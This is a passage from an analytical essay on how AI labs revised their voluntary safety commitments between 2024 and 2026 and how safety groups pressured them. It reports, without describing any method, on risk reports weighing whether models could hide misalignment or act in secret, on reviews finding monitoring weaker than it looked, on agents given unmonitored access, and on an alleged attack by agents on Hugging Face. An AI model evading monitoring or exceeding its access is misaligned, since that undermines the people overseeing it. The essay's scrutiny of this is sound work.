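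The same researcher still thought that critics were criticizing the wrong thing. Labs use their models internally before they sell them, and he expected most of the risk to come from that use, so a report published at release would come too late anyway. That is a good objection to the Seoul commitments as a safety measure. But Google was weeks late with a six-page document, which gives outsiders little reason to expect it to keep a more demanding promise.

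### OpenAI's rule about rivals

OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, allowed the company to release a model only if its risk scored "medium" or lower after safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaced it on 15 April 2025 and concentrated on three areas of dangerous capability, including biological and chemical. OpenAI also stopped requiring tests for the ability to spread disinformation and undermine democracy.

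A clause about competitors attracted more criticism. In its announcement of the new framework, OpenAI wrote that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It set four conditions: it would first have to rigorously confirm that the risks had changed, tell the public it was making an adjustment, judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

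OpenAI's reason was that one company's safeguards achieve less once another company has released the same dangerous capability without them. If anyone can get help with a weapon from a rival's model, OpenAI's model prevents little harm by refusing. Fortune (2025) quoted several critics, including Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute.

The four conditions are real limits, and the promised public announcement would let outsiders see when OpenAI used the clause. But the condition about overall risk becomes easier to meet as rivals behave worse. Once a careless developer has released a dangerous model, a second one adds less to the danger, so OpenAI could more easily conclude that weaker safeguards would make no meaningful difference. The condition about staying more careful than the rival has a similar weakness, since a company can cut its safeguards a lot and still be more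 careful than a rival that has almost none. If several labs adopted the same clause, the least careful developer would influence the standards of all of them.

With this clause, OpenAI rewrote its commitment publicly and in advance so that it would be less binding in a race. Publishing the clause broke no promise and did not by itself lower any safeguard.

### Anthropic's revisions

Anthropic keeps a public log of changes to its policy, where it also admits some failures. In October 2024 it reported that it had finished one round of tests three days after the policy's three-month deadline. In some tests, it had not used basic techniques for drawing out what a model can do. Others were not designed to meet the policy's requirement of showing that its models were still a safe distance below a danger threshold. Anthropic judged that these failures had created minimal risk at most. Strictly speaking,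 they were broken promises, though small ones, and the public learned of them from Anthropic.

Anthropic (2026) records how it then changed the rules, and the two later revisions caused more argument:

| Date | Earlier rule | New rule | Anthropic's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Test models every three months | Test models every six months | Avoids rushed, poorer tests |
| May 2025 | Security standard excludes only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" | Standard excludes all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones | A "minor revision" |
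| February 2026 | Pause training if safeguards fall behind | No such commitment, but regular public safety goals and risk reports | Competition and a lack of regulation |

In May 2025, Anthropic dropped its promise that security at ASL-3, the third of its "AI safety levels", would protect against a skilled employee acting alone. This security is meant to stop people from stealing a model's weights, the numbers that the model learns in training and that anyone would need to run a copy.

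Anthropic changed the promise on 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, the first of its models to which the ASL-3 rules applied. The new text may have described more honestly what the company's security could do, since thefts by skilled insiders are hard to prevent. But a company that cannot meet a standard can also delay the model until it does, and the policy's readers had reason to expect that.

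The February 2026 revision went much further. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that the old policy paired each capability level with the safeguards needed to keep risk acceptable, and committed Anthropic to pausing if it could not provide them. PC Gamer quotes the original wording, which said the system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" when safety procedures fall behind. Version 3.0 removed this commitment. Anthropic said it would instead publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, with dated goals for its safety work, and Risk Reports covering all its released models.

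Anthropic gave competition as a main reason. In a statement reported by Firstpost, the company blamed "heightened competition" and the absence of effective regulation. One executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", a remark that Semafor also quoted. The chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

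Nobody has shown that the old rule required a pause on the day Anthropic dropped it, so this too was a promise rewritten before it constrained the company. But the rule may have been close to requiring one. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had published its judgement that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached a threshold for automating AI research, but added that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Crossing that threshold would have obliged the company to make a detailed written case that it had dealt with the most immediate risks from misaligned models. If it could not make that case, it would have had to pause.

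People also disagreed about how firm the promise had been. One defender of version 3.0 accepted that readers could easily have thought Anthropic was binding itself in advance, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. A longtime critic answered that it was more than an impression. He said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company in this way, and that he should hold it accountable. If he is right, staff described the commitment in private as firmer than the public text made it, and outsiders who trusted them had more reason to feel misled than those who had only read the policy.

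### The case for changing the rules

Nobody had written such rules before 2023, and the first ones involved much guesswork. Anthropic's old policy required it to test with a safety margin that its researchers did not know how to measure, and the policy's tasks for judging a model's independence were explicitly placeholders. A lab that followed such rules strictly might spend its effort on the wrong tests. It might even pause over a model that was not dangerous and then have less time, money and influence when a dangerous one arrived.

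The second argument is about the race. In a LessWrong comment, Roger Dearnaley illustrated Anthropic's position with rough numbers, supposing that the arrival of very powerful AI has an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic builds it and 60% if another lab does. On these numbers, Anthropic would make a good outcome less likely by stopping alone. If it has an even chance of getting there first, for example, staying in the race gives a 70% chance of a good outcome, and dropping out gives 60%.

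The argument also leaves out the effect of Anthropic's own progress, which may push its rivals to hurry and leave everyone less time for safety work. In the example, if that lowers every lab's chance of success by more than ten percentage points, Anthropic does more harm by racing than by stopping, even though it is the most careful competitor. Dario Amodei admits this tension in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), where he writes that a leading company can pull the others towards better practices more strongly, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". Nobody knows how large that effect is.

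Defenders can also point out that Anthropic made its changes in public. It published each new version of the policy and, for most of them, a marked-up copy showing the changes. A company could have attracted less notice by keeping the pause commitment on paper and interpreting the thresholds so generously that no model ever reached them. The new policy also has targets that outsiders can follow. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes one target, which was to build a system that could find ways around the company's protections against biological and chemical weapons at least as well as all the outside hackers it pays to do so. Anthropic finished the system in October 2026, nearly three months early.

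### Why critics were not satisfied

A commitment to pause is useful only if pausing would put the lab at a disadvantage. A lab with no competitors would not need one, because it could stop whenever it was worried. Anthropic's commitment was supposed to hold when rivals were moving fast and the temptation to continue was strongest, which is the situation Anthropic described when it gave the commitment up. That competition was already foreseeable in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise even though OpenAI and Google were larger.

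The argument that the thresholds were guesswork justifies a smaller change than the one Anthropic made. A company can redraw a bad threshold and still agree to stop when a model crosses it. Anthropic could also have made its pause conditional on rivals pausing, by saying publicly which ones would have to stop and what evidence it would accept. That would have answered the worry about handing them the lead. Version 3.0 did include an appendix on commitments related to competitors, but its recommendations for the whole industry were not binding.

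In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reported that many people who followed the company closely believed it had broken its commitments. Some said lab promises were not "worth the paper that they were never printed on". Many now expected Anthropic to make some effort on safety, but not enough to interfere much with its business. He asked why any other lab should make such a commitment if Anthropic could not.

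No one has shown that the lab broke the text of its policy, though it may have gone back on what employees told people in private. The criticism applies either way, because voluntary commitments were supposed to replace law or prepare the way for it, and a rule that a company may delete whenever it becomes burdensome does neither well.

### Why it hurt more than OpenAI's failures

After the broken compute promise and the exit agreements, the safety community had little trust left in OpenAI. A critic could still have concluded that OpenAI was a bad company and that safety researchers should work at a better one.

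Anthropic had come out of the safety community and had invented the kind of policy that the other labs then copied. When it gave up its pause commitment, people could no longer blame only Sam Altman's character or OpenAI's management. Those who thought Anthropic's leaders were sincere had to consider that competition could lead even sincere leaders to abandon their commitments. Joe Benton and Jacob Coxon gave much the same explanation when they left Anthropic later that year.

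OpenAI had kept its exit agreements secret, whereas Anthropic announced its retreat and gave reasons. Anthropic's retreat should therefore lower confidence in what it will do under pressure more than confidence in what it tells the public.

Opinion of Anthropic was divided. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, praised the company for taking stands that hurt its own interests but thought its safety culture was still inadequate. He wrote that a company can be the best available and still not good enough. Others were harsher. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in November 2026, shortly before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety published a statement that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. Several prominent researchers had broken with Anthropic in the preceding months, some because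 they thought it had pushed the industry towards AI that builds better AI. The loss of the pause commitment was therefore only one of several grievances.

### How outside evaluators judge the new assurances

Since Anthropic no longer promises to stop, its Risk Reports matter more. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues step by step that the company's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through their own misaligned behaviour. It claims, among other things, that the models probably cannot do much dangerous work in secret, that the misalignment Anthropic knows about would cause little harm, and that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely. An outside reader can dispute any of these steps, which is harder to do with a general assurance that a model is safe.

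Anthropic also reported failures. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* discusses several, including one in which AI agents had access to sensitive resources without monitoring or restrictions. He said he had been wrong to doubt that regular risk reports would be useful.

METR, the independent evaluator that Benton joined, reviewed the argument about misalignment in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as their best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They judged the report far from adequate for ruling out misalignment with confidence, and they were not sure that its methods would reveal a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had removed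 from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders could tell.

This is much less reassuring than agreement that the risk is low. If the models are safe because they are weak, that assurance will no longer hold as they improve, and the methods that produced it may not show when that happens. An if-then rule has the same problem, since a lab that cannot detect danger would not know when to pause.

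The review's terms limit how much it can prove. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report and described their work as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have redacted the review or blocked its publication but did neither, and METR said none of its conclusions had been changed. Still, readers had to rely on the company's willingness to let criticism appear.

Those terms improved on 15 October, when Anthropic announced that six METR staff would get company computers, desks, and nearly the same access to its internal tools and systems as its own risk team. Anthropic would not be able to veto publication of their risk analysis, according to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026). METR's second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), followed on 5 November. Anthropic shared a private version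 of its report and extensive unpublished data for this review. The evaluators again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but they found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

Thresholds are only useful if someone outside the lab can say when a model has crossed them. Anthropic was easier to check by that standard in November 2026 than under its stricter 2023 policy. But METR can only publish its opinion, and Anthropic still decides what to do about it.

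### A pause that no rule required

In April 2026, after readers asked about version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic added a sentence clarifying that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment. He wrote that no safety incident had prompted the delay. OpenAI had also slowed down that autumn, but because of safety problems.

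He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic was also moving more than 100 people, some of them senior, from building models to safety and security work. This weakens the claim that a lab cannot slow down alone, at least for short periods. Investors did not immediately punish the company either. Nolan reported that Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the news.

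The delay was far shorter than the pause envisaged in the old policy, which would have lasted until the safeguards were ready. Amodei still described stopping AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable". He wanted the law to impose a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a lab used a much more powerful model to help build the next one, while Anthropic would try 14 days on its own. The difference gives some idea of how much restraint the company thinks it can exercise if its competitors don't do the same.

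Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which publishes AI forecasts, welcomed the essay but thought it did not go far enough. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), he argued that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. Because the American lead over China is much shorter than that, he thought an international agreement was probably necessary. He also thought that pausing AI research soon would show China that the United States was serious.

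Amodei hoped to formalise Anthropic's voluntary steps over time. On 2 December the newest version of the policy listed by Anthropic (2026) was still 3.4, which had taken effect in July, so the delay was a company decision that Anthropic could reverse. Readers of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) on LessWrong disagreed about how much the delay was worth. One asked whether Anthropic might have finished pretraining some models and moved on to the next stage of work on them, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that if Anthropic were using the announcement as cover to keep racing, someone inside the company would blow the whistle.

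## Which kinds of outside pressure did safety groups take up?

Safety groups mostly used pressure that lawyers, researchers and policy staff could apply from their desks. They scored companies on how well they kept their promises, petitioned state officials and signed public statements. Far fewer people demonstrated outside the labs, and only a handful went on hunger strike.

The campaign against OpenAI's plan to free its business from its non-profit had the clearest result. OpenAI dropped the main part of the plan and accepted legal conditions on the rest. But the campaigners had an unusual advantage, because two state attorneys general had the power to block the plan and had begun to examine it before the main open letter appeared.

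### Watchdogs

One modest way to pressure a lab is to write down what it should do, or what it has promised, and check whether it does it. Zach Stein-Perlman's website, AI Lab Watch, listed steps labs could take to make AI safer and graded each company on them. In *Introducing AI Lab Watch*, he described the project as unincorporated, unfunded and "just me". No company scored above 5% in the category for preparing to protect its models from the best state hackers by the time AI massively speeds up research. Stein-Perlman stopped maintaining the site in September 2025.

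The Midas Project, a non-profit founded in 2024, was hardly bigger. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, was still its only employee in October 2025. Its Seoul Commitment Tracker rated companies on the safety frameworks they had promised at the Seoul summit. *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (Journal of Cyber Policy) says the tracker credited OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with addressing serious risks such as biological weapons and deceptive AI. In June 2025 the Midas Project and another watchdog, the Tech Oversight Project, published "The OpenAI Files", which Fortune (2025) described as a long collection of concerns about OpenAI's governance, culture and leaders.

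At first, a watchdog could only embarrass a company that ignored its own safety framework. California's SB 53 made large developers' published commitments legally binding, so a prosecutor could now act on a watchdog's allegation. In February 2026, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking this law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Fortune (2026) reported that Sam Altman had called it the first model to reach the "high" cybersecurity category in OpenAI's framework. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had not kept its commitments for models in that category.

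Better-staffed institutions also graded the labs, and their grades did not always agree. Wang, Huang and colleagues scored 16 companies on the eight voluntary commitments they had made to the White House in 2023. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, and the average was 54%. The Future of Life Institute's index of July 2026 put Anthropic first, but with only a C+, and gave OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C each, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The two exercises measured different things. The first relied on what companies disclosed about a fixed list of promises, so a company that publishes a lot can score well even if outsiders think its safety work is poor.

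It is hard to point to a safety decision that a lab made because of a bad grade. Watchdogs had been grading the labs for two years when the institute's 2026 report found that the largest companies had weakened key commitments. The grades were more useful to others who wanted to pressure the labs, since a journalist or legislator could cite them without reading every company's policy.

### OpenAI's plan to remove its non-profit's control

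OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023 but soon had to take him back. *What OpenAI told California's Attorney General*, an article on the EA Forum, reports that investors then objected to the non-profit's control of the company, and that OpenAI began planning in 2024 to remove that control.

On 27 December 2024 OpenAI (2024) published its plan to turn its commercial company into a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of others it affects. This corporation would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business", and the non-profit would own shares in it and hire staff to pursue charitable work in areas such as health care, education and science. OpenAI said it needed far more capital than it had imagined, and that investors providing such large sums wanted ordinary shares. It also complained that its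 existing structure did not let the board directly consider the interests of those who would finance the mission.

The main response from campaigners came in April 2025, when Not for Private Gain's *An Open Letter* (2025) asked the attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is headquartered, to stop the plan. Goldman (2025), in *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG*, counted more than 30 experts among the signatories, including nine former OpenAI employees, one of whom was Daniel Kokotajlo. Other signatories included Stuart Russell, Geoffrey Hinton, several law professors, and staff of Encode and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a group founded in 2024 by the lawyer Tyler Whitmer.

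The letter's argument relied on charity law and did not require readers to believe that AI was dangerous. OpenAI's legal purpose was to ensure that AGI benefits humanity, not to build AGI or make money from it. Greg Brockman had said in 2019 that "the true mission isn't for OpenAI to build AGI". Under a 1991 Delaware ruling, people who run a charity with a limited purpose have a special duty to advance that purpose. The signatories argued that control of a leading AI company served OpenAI's purpose better than any sum of money could, and that the directors therefore could not sell it at any price. They compared the plan to a nuclear safety charity selling its control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to fund other good causes.

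They also argued that the plan would change who could take OpenAI to court. The attorneys general could enforce the non-profit's duty to the public. If control passed to a public benefit corporation, only its shareholders could sue over how it balanced profit and public benefit, and shareholders would usually want more profit.

OpenAI's best defence was that it could not help humanity if it fell behind its rivals. The signatories replied that keeping up helps the mission only if the world is better off with OpenAI building AGI before somebody else does. They doubted this, citing the broken promise of computing power, the exit agreements and OpenAI's lobbying against regulation it claimed to support. People who had once used such controversies to decide whether to work at OpenAI were now using them as evidence in a legal campaign, to argue that officials should restrain the company.

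The letter also questioned whether the plan was necessary. Investors wanted OpenAI to lift the limits on their profits, but a company can do that without ending its non-profit's control. On 5 May 2025, less than two weeks after the letter appeared, OpenAI (2025) announced a similar arrangement, in which the non-profit would keep control while the company moved to ordinary shares. It said it had decided this after hearing from "civic leaders" and talking to the two attorneys general.

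Campaigners were dissatisfied because "control" could mean anything from running the company to electing its directors once a year. They wrote to the attorneys general again on 12 May, and the negotiations continued until October.

### What the attorneys general secured

The attorneys general announced on 28 October 2025 that they would not object to the revised plan, and published the conditions. Not for Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) counted 20 concessions and compared the result with both the old structure and the December plan:

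| | Structure from 2019 | Plan of December 2024 | Outcome in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission comes before profit | Yes | No | Only in safety and security decisions |
| Non-profit's control | Full control of management | None beyond a minority shareholder's | Appoints directors, can remove them, and must approve safety and security decisions |
| Oversight by attorneys general | Yes, through the non-profit | No | Yes, over the non-profit's remaining powers and the 20 conditions |
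| Non-profit governs AGI | Yes | No | No |
| Non-profit's financial stake | About 2%, plus all profits above the cap | Reportedly 9–19% | 26%, plus a right to more shares if the company's value rises tenfold |

The campaigners were slightly unfair to the December plan when they wrote that OpenAI had not committed to making its mission the new corporation's public benefit, since the company's announcement proposed this. The practical difference between that plan and the current rules is still large. The plan would have let directors weigh the mission against profit in every decision, but they must now ignore profit when they decide about safety and security.

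The condition most relevant to catastrophic risk concerns the non-profit's Safety and Security Committee. The committee can require OpenAI to reduce a risk or halt a release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair may not sit on the corporation's board. The memorandum that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General's Office (2025) describes this as a power the committee "has and will continue to have", so the settlement mainly protected an existing power. The settlement also gave California regular meetings with OpenAI's directors and senior staff, and 21 days' notice before the non-profit agrees to certain major changes, such as a change of control. The state may hire experts to review those changes at OpenAI's expense.

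Whitmer assessed the outcome in 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, a podcast recorded a week later. He thought it much better than the December plan and arguably better than the situation before it, since few people had been sure that the attorneys general were paying attention. But he called it "a bad deal compared to what OpenAI should have been". His greatest regret concerned AGI, which OpenAI had once reserved for the non-profit to govern and excluded from Microsoft's rights to its technology. Now the corporation could sell AGI like any other product, and Microsoft would have rights to it until 2032.

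The new controls also had weak points. Almost everyone on the non-profit's board also sat on the corporation's board, so they would be supervising themselves. Two-thirds of the shareholders could also dismiss directors, though no more than a third of the board in any year. The safety committee had four part-time directors and no permanent staff. Whitmer's host, Rob Wiblin, wondered whether the committee's members would have the "intestinal fortitude" to block a product worth billions. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the non-profit's control was "illusory", because the non-profit had never imposed its values on the business.

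A committee that halted a release might also face the same opposition from staff and Microsoft that defeated the board in 2023. The settlement helps in one respect, because the attorneys general own no shares in OpenAI and could sue if the non-profit's directors neglected their duty.

### How much credit the campaigners deserve

The order of events makes it hard to say that the campaigners caused OpenAI's retreat. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) states that Attorney General Kathy Jennings opened her review on 9 October 2024, after news of OpenAI's intentions and more than six months before the April letter. Delaware law makes her the representative of a charity's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". California's Rob Bonta has a similar duty to supervise charitable assets, and he said in *Attorney General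 Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025) that his office had spent a year and a half investigating. Both offices could demand documents that the campaigners never saw, and Jennings hired a law firm and financial advisers.

Taylor (2025), writing as chair of OpenAI's board, said in *Built to benefit everyone* that the company had made several changes because of its talks with the officials. The "civic leaders" in OpenAI's May announcement may have included some of the letter's signatories, but OpenAI did not name them.

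Whitmer doubted that anyone would ever know how much outside advocacy had achieved. He thought his coalition had helped by explaining to busy officials how ordinary questions of corporate governance looked if AGI really was coming, and by showing them that they would have support if they stood up to a very rich opponent. As a small sign of influence, he noted that one of the agreements used the word "primacy", which the coalition had used in its letters and which is not a standard legal term. That is thin evidence, but his general account is plausible. Only the attorneys general had the power to force changes, and they could have done so without the campaigners, who probably had most effect on the details.

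The campaign is also hard to repeat because it relied on charity law, and OpenAI was the only leading lab controlled by a charity. Google DeepMind belongs to an ordinary company, and Anthropic was already a public benefit corporation.

One of the conditions did lead to a familiar kind of cooperation, with a safety researcher joining the non-profit's board. It gave OpenAI a year to have a second non-profit director who did not sit on the corporation's board, and OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano in September 2026. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the first year, called this the bare minimum and pointed out that it left nine of the eleven directors on both boards. OpenAI deserves some credit for choosing an alignment researcher, since it could have met the condition by having an existing director leave the corporation's board, but outside pressure had helped create the position he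 filled.

California also kept using its powers. ABC News' *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards* (2026) reports that Bonta sued OpenAI in November 2026, accusing it of endangering the public. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* concerns the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, which the state says involved hundreds of agents and lasted about two and a half days. Bonta sued under general laws on unfair business practices and public nuisance, so he did not need the 2025 settlement to bring the case.

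### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

While the negotiations were under way, OpenAI subpoenaed groups that opposed it. NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025) reported that at least seven non-profits critical of OpenAI had received subpoenas as part of its legal battle with Elon Musk. One was the San Francisco Foundation, a local charity rather than an AI safety group.

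*OpenAI’s Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) reports that OpenAI served two subpoenas on Nathan Calvin in early August 2025, one for Encode and one for him personally. Calvin said that a sheriff's deputy knocked as he and his wife sat down to dinner. In an account quoted in *OpenAI #15* (Mowshowitz), he wrote that OpenAI had asked for all his private communications about SB 53, which Encode was then supporting. He waited to speak publicly until Newsom had signed the bill, so as not to distract from it. *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI — then the subpoenas came* (Field, 2025) reports that Johnston learned of his own subpoena on 19 August, when a roommate texted that a man was at their door with legal papers.

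Jason Kwon, responding for OpenAI, said the company wanted to know whether its critics had conflicts of interest or ties to competitors. He said Encode had become part of the wider case by siding with Musk early in his lawsuit. The Decoder also reported that Kwon considered sending a deputy normal procedure. According to Kwon, OpenAI had not opposed SB 53 and had only submitted comments on aligning it with other standards.

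Calvin replied that Musk had nothing to do with Encode and that OpenAI was using the lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate its critics. Johnston said the Midas Project had never spoken to Musk or taken his money, and had called Musk's company xAI much worse than OpenAI. He said he would have told OpenAI this if it had asked. He also said that insurers had refused to cover his organisation because of news reports about the subpoena.

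Kwon's reason explains part of what OpenAI did. A company in a lawsuit with a competitor may reasonably ask whether that competitor is funding a campaign against it, and Encode had publicly supported Musk's side. But OpenAI did not need every message about a state bill, or all of the Midas Project's communications with journalists, to find out who was funding the groups. Whatever OpenAI intended, the demands were a serious burden for an organisation with one employee. They did not stop either group. The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 a few months later, and Calvin became one of the most prominent critics of Anthropic's draft federal bill in 2026.

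The episode also showed that people who campaigned against a lab could end up having to hire a lawyer. Members of the safety community had not faced that risk when they advised labs in private, though they might have lost access to a lab's leaders.

### The call to prohibit superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute organised a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The signatories wanted the ban to last until there was broad scientific agreement that superintelligence could be developed safely and controllably, and strong public support for developing it. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, three of the best-known scientists who warn about AI risk, signed it. So did people outside the field, including Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the conservative broadcaster Steve Bannon.

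The six-month pause in the institute's 2023 letter would have stopped the labs' current work immediately. The new statement had no time limit, but it covered only a technology that did not yet exist, so a signatory could support it and still be content for labs to keep improving today's products. It also left open who would enforce the ban and how to recognise a system on the way to superintelligence. These omissions made it easier for people with different politics to sign, but they also make a signature poor evidence of support for any particular law.

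Bengio and Russell had also signed the 2023 letter, before any of the five controversies, so their signatures on this statement are not evidence that they changed their minds. Altman had signed a different statement in 2023 saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, but he did not sign this one, and the labs continued their work.

### Protests outside the labs

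In June 2025, PauseAI demonstrated at Google DeepMind in London over the late safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the protesters called a violation of Google's Seoul commitments. PauseAI called it the largest AI safety protest ever, although news outlets reported only dozens of protesters. The late report was an unusual target for a group that wants a global halt to frontier AI. By asking Google to keep its commitments, PauseAI gave people who did not support a pause a reason to take its side.

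That helped with the British politicians' open letter in August. Its 60 signatories came from more than ten parties, far more than are likely to endorse a halt to AI development. The protest cannot have caused Google to publish the safety report, which had already come out in April. PauseAI did obtain a public answer from the company, press coverage and a list of sympathetic lawmakers.

PauseAI also encouraged US volunteers to contact their senators about a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. The Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025. PauseAI's supporters were one small group among many opponents, and given the margin, the vote would almost certainly have gone the same way without them.

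Some activists thought ordinary demonstrations were too easy to ignore. Michaël Trazzi had attended a small, brief PauseAI protest and found it frustrating. He told Transformer that one day outside an office does not put pressure on a company, and that protesters had to get attention by "coming every day, by actually being annoying". On 5 September 2025 he announced a hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London office, inspired partly by Gandhi's fasts. Denys Sheremet flew in from Amsterdam two days later to join him.

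Guido Reichstadter, a co-founder of Stop AI, had begun a separate hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco office on 2 September. He demanded that the company stop its "reckless actions" and that its managers and staff do everything in their power to halt the race to AGI. Trazzi and Sheremet also wanted an end to the race. Other activists fasted in India. These strikers addressed the companies, whereas climate campaigners on hunger strike have usually addressed governments.

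Trazzi's strike lasted a week. Neither company gave up its plans, and a few people were very unlikely to persuade one to abandon its main business. PauseAI had the more attainable hope that Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei would come out and explain why they were building a technology that both had said might kill everyone. The strikes attracted a good deal of media attention, but their influence is harder to measure. Anthropic's decisions to delay a model and move staff to safety work came more than a year later, and the company didn't mention protesters when it explained them.

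All these protests were small. The three men who fasted in London and San Francisco received more coverage than most demonstrations many times larger. PauseAI had just over 600 members in September 2025, and a little over 50 people had attended its first conference, in London, earlier that year. Holly Elmore of PauseAI US said on a podcast in 2024 that her group's protests were often very small because the people who really understood AI safety "tend to not like protesting".

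### Who joined which kind of pressure

Established organisations joined the professional campaigns more readily than the protests. Encode, LASST, the Center for AI Policy and the Center for Humane Technology all signed the April 2025 letter, either as organisations or through their staff. The former OpenAI employees who signed included the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had defended his former colleagues' sincerity a year earlier. 80,000 Hours, which still listed selected OpenAI jobs in 2024, gave Whitmer several hours on its podcast to explain how the attorneys general could restrain the company. No organisation backed the three hunger strikers. Even PauseAI, which expressed "a huge amount of respect" for them, announced that they were acting on their own.

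But the letter does not show that the whole field had changed its view. Most of the organisations that signed worked on law, policy or consumer protection, and no large technical research group signed as an institution. Such groups often need a lab's cooperation to study its models, so they may have chosen not to sign even if their staff agreed with the letter.

The Future of Life Institute worked on both sides of the divide. It graded the labs and organised the superintelligence statement, and in 2025 it gave PauseAI the money to hire its first policy director. Individuals sometimes crossed the divide too. David Krueger, an AI safety academic, joined a panel at PauseAI's London conference, which also included workshops on organising and activism.

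## How far did opinion among researchers and community members move?

By the spring of 2024, before OpenAI's Superalignment leaders resigned and the public learned about the company's exit agreements, most alignment researchers who answered a survey wanted AI development to pause or slow down dramatically. Later polls found support for a global pause and for more spending on advocacy. But nobody asked comparable groups the same question before and after the controversies, so the polls cannot show how far opinion moved. None of the main surveys measured trust in the labs or sympathy with protesters.

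### Four attitudes that people often merge

Talk of a turn against the labs usually combines four attitudes, and a person can hold any one of them without the others.

| Attitude | How someone could hold it without the others | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Distrust of the labs | Conor Barnes stopped trusting OpenAI's leaders but went on advertising some of its jobs | Interviews and public statements |
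| Support for a pause | One Anthropic employee favoured a global halt but wanted his company to have more influence | Surveys and polls from 2024 and 2025 |
| Support for advocacy | A policy adviser could want more lobbying for audits and oppose a pause | A survey from 2026, and some interviews |
| Sympathy with protesters | A researcher could admire the hunger strikers and think labs should carry on | Turnout at protests, which is a poor substitute |

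*Our current big stupid*, by a PauseAI volunteer who disclosed the connection, cites a survey showing that most alignment researchers wanted a pause or a dramatic slowdown, and recommends PauseAI as a way to act on that view. But the survey included no question about demonstrations, and a researcher who wants a pause may think that demonstrations make one less likely.

### Alignment researchers in early 2024

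The survey came from AE Studio, a for-profit company that also does alignment research. The company posted a call for respondents, *Survey for alignment researchers*, on the Alignment Forum and offered to donate $40 to a safety organisation for each researcher who filled in the form. By 9 March 2024 it had enough responses to stop the donations. About 125 researchers took part. According to AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, the company recruited nearly all of them through posts on LessWrong and the EA Forum.

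AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* reports that more than 60% of respondents agreed at least somewhat with the statement "I currently support pausing or dramatically slowing AI development". They rated this and other statements on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".

Of the five controversies, only the board crisis could have affected that result, which AE Studio published on 3 May 2024. The Superalignment departures and the exit agreements became news in mid-May. The labs' letters about SB 1047 came that summer, and the arguments over weakened safety commitments came in 2025 and 2026.

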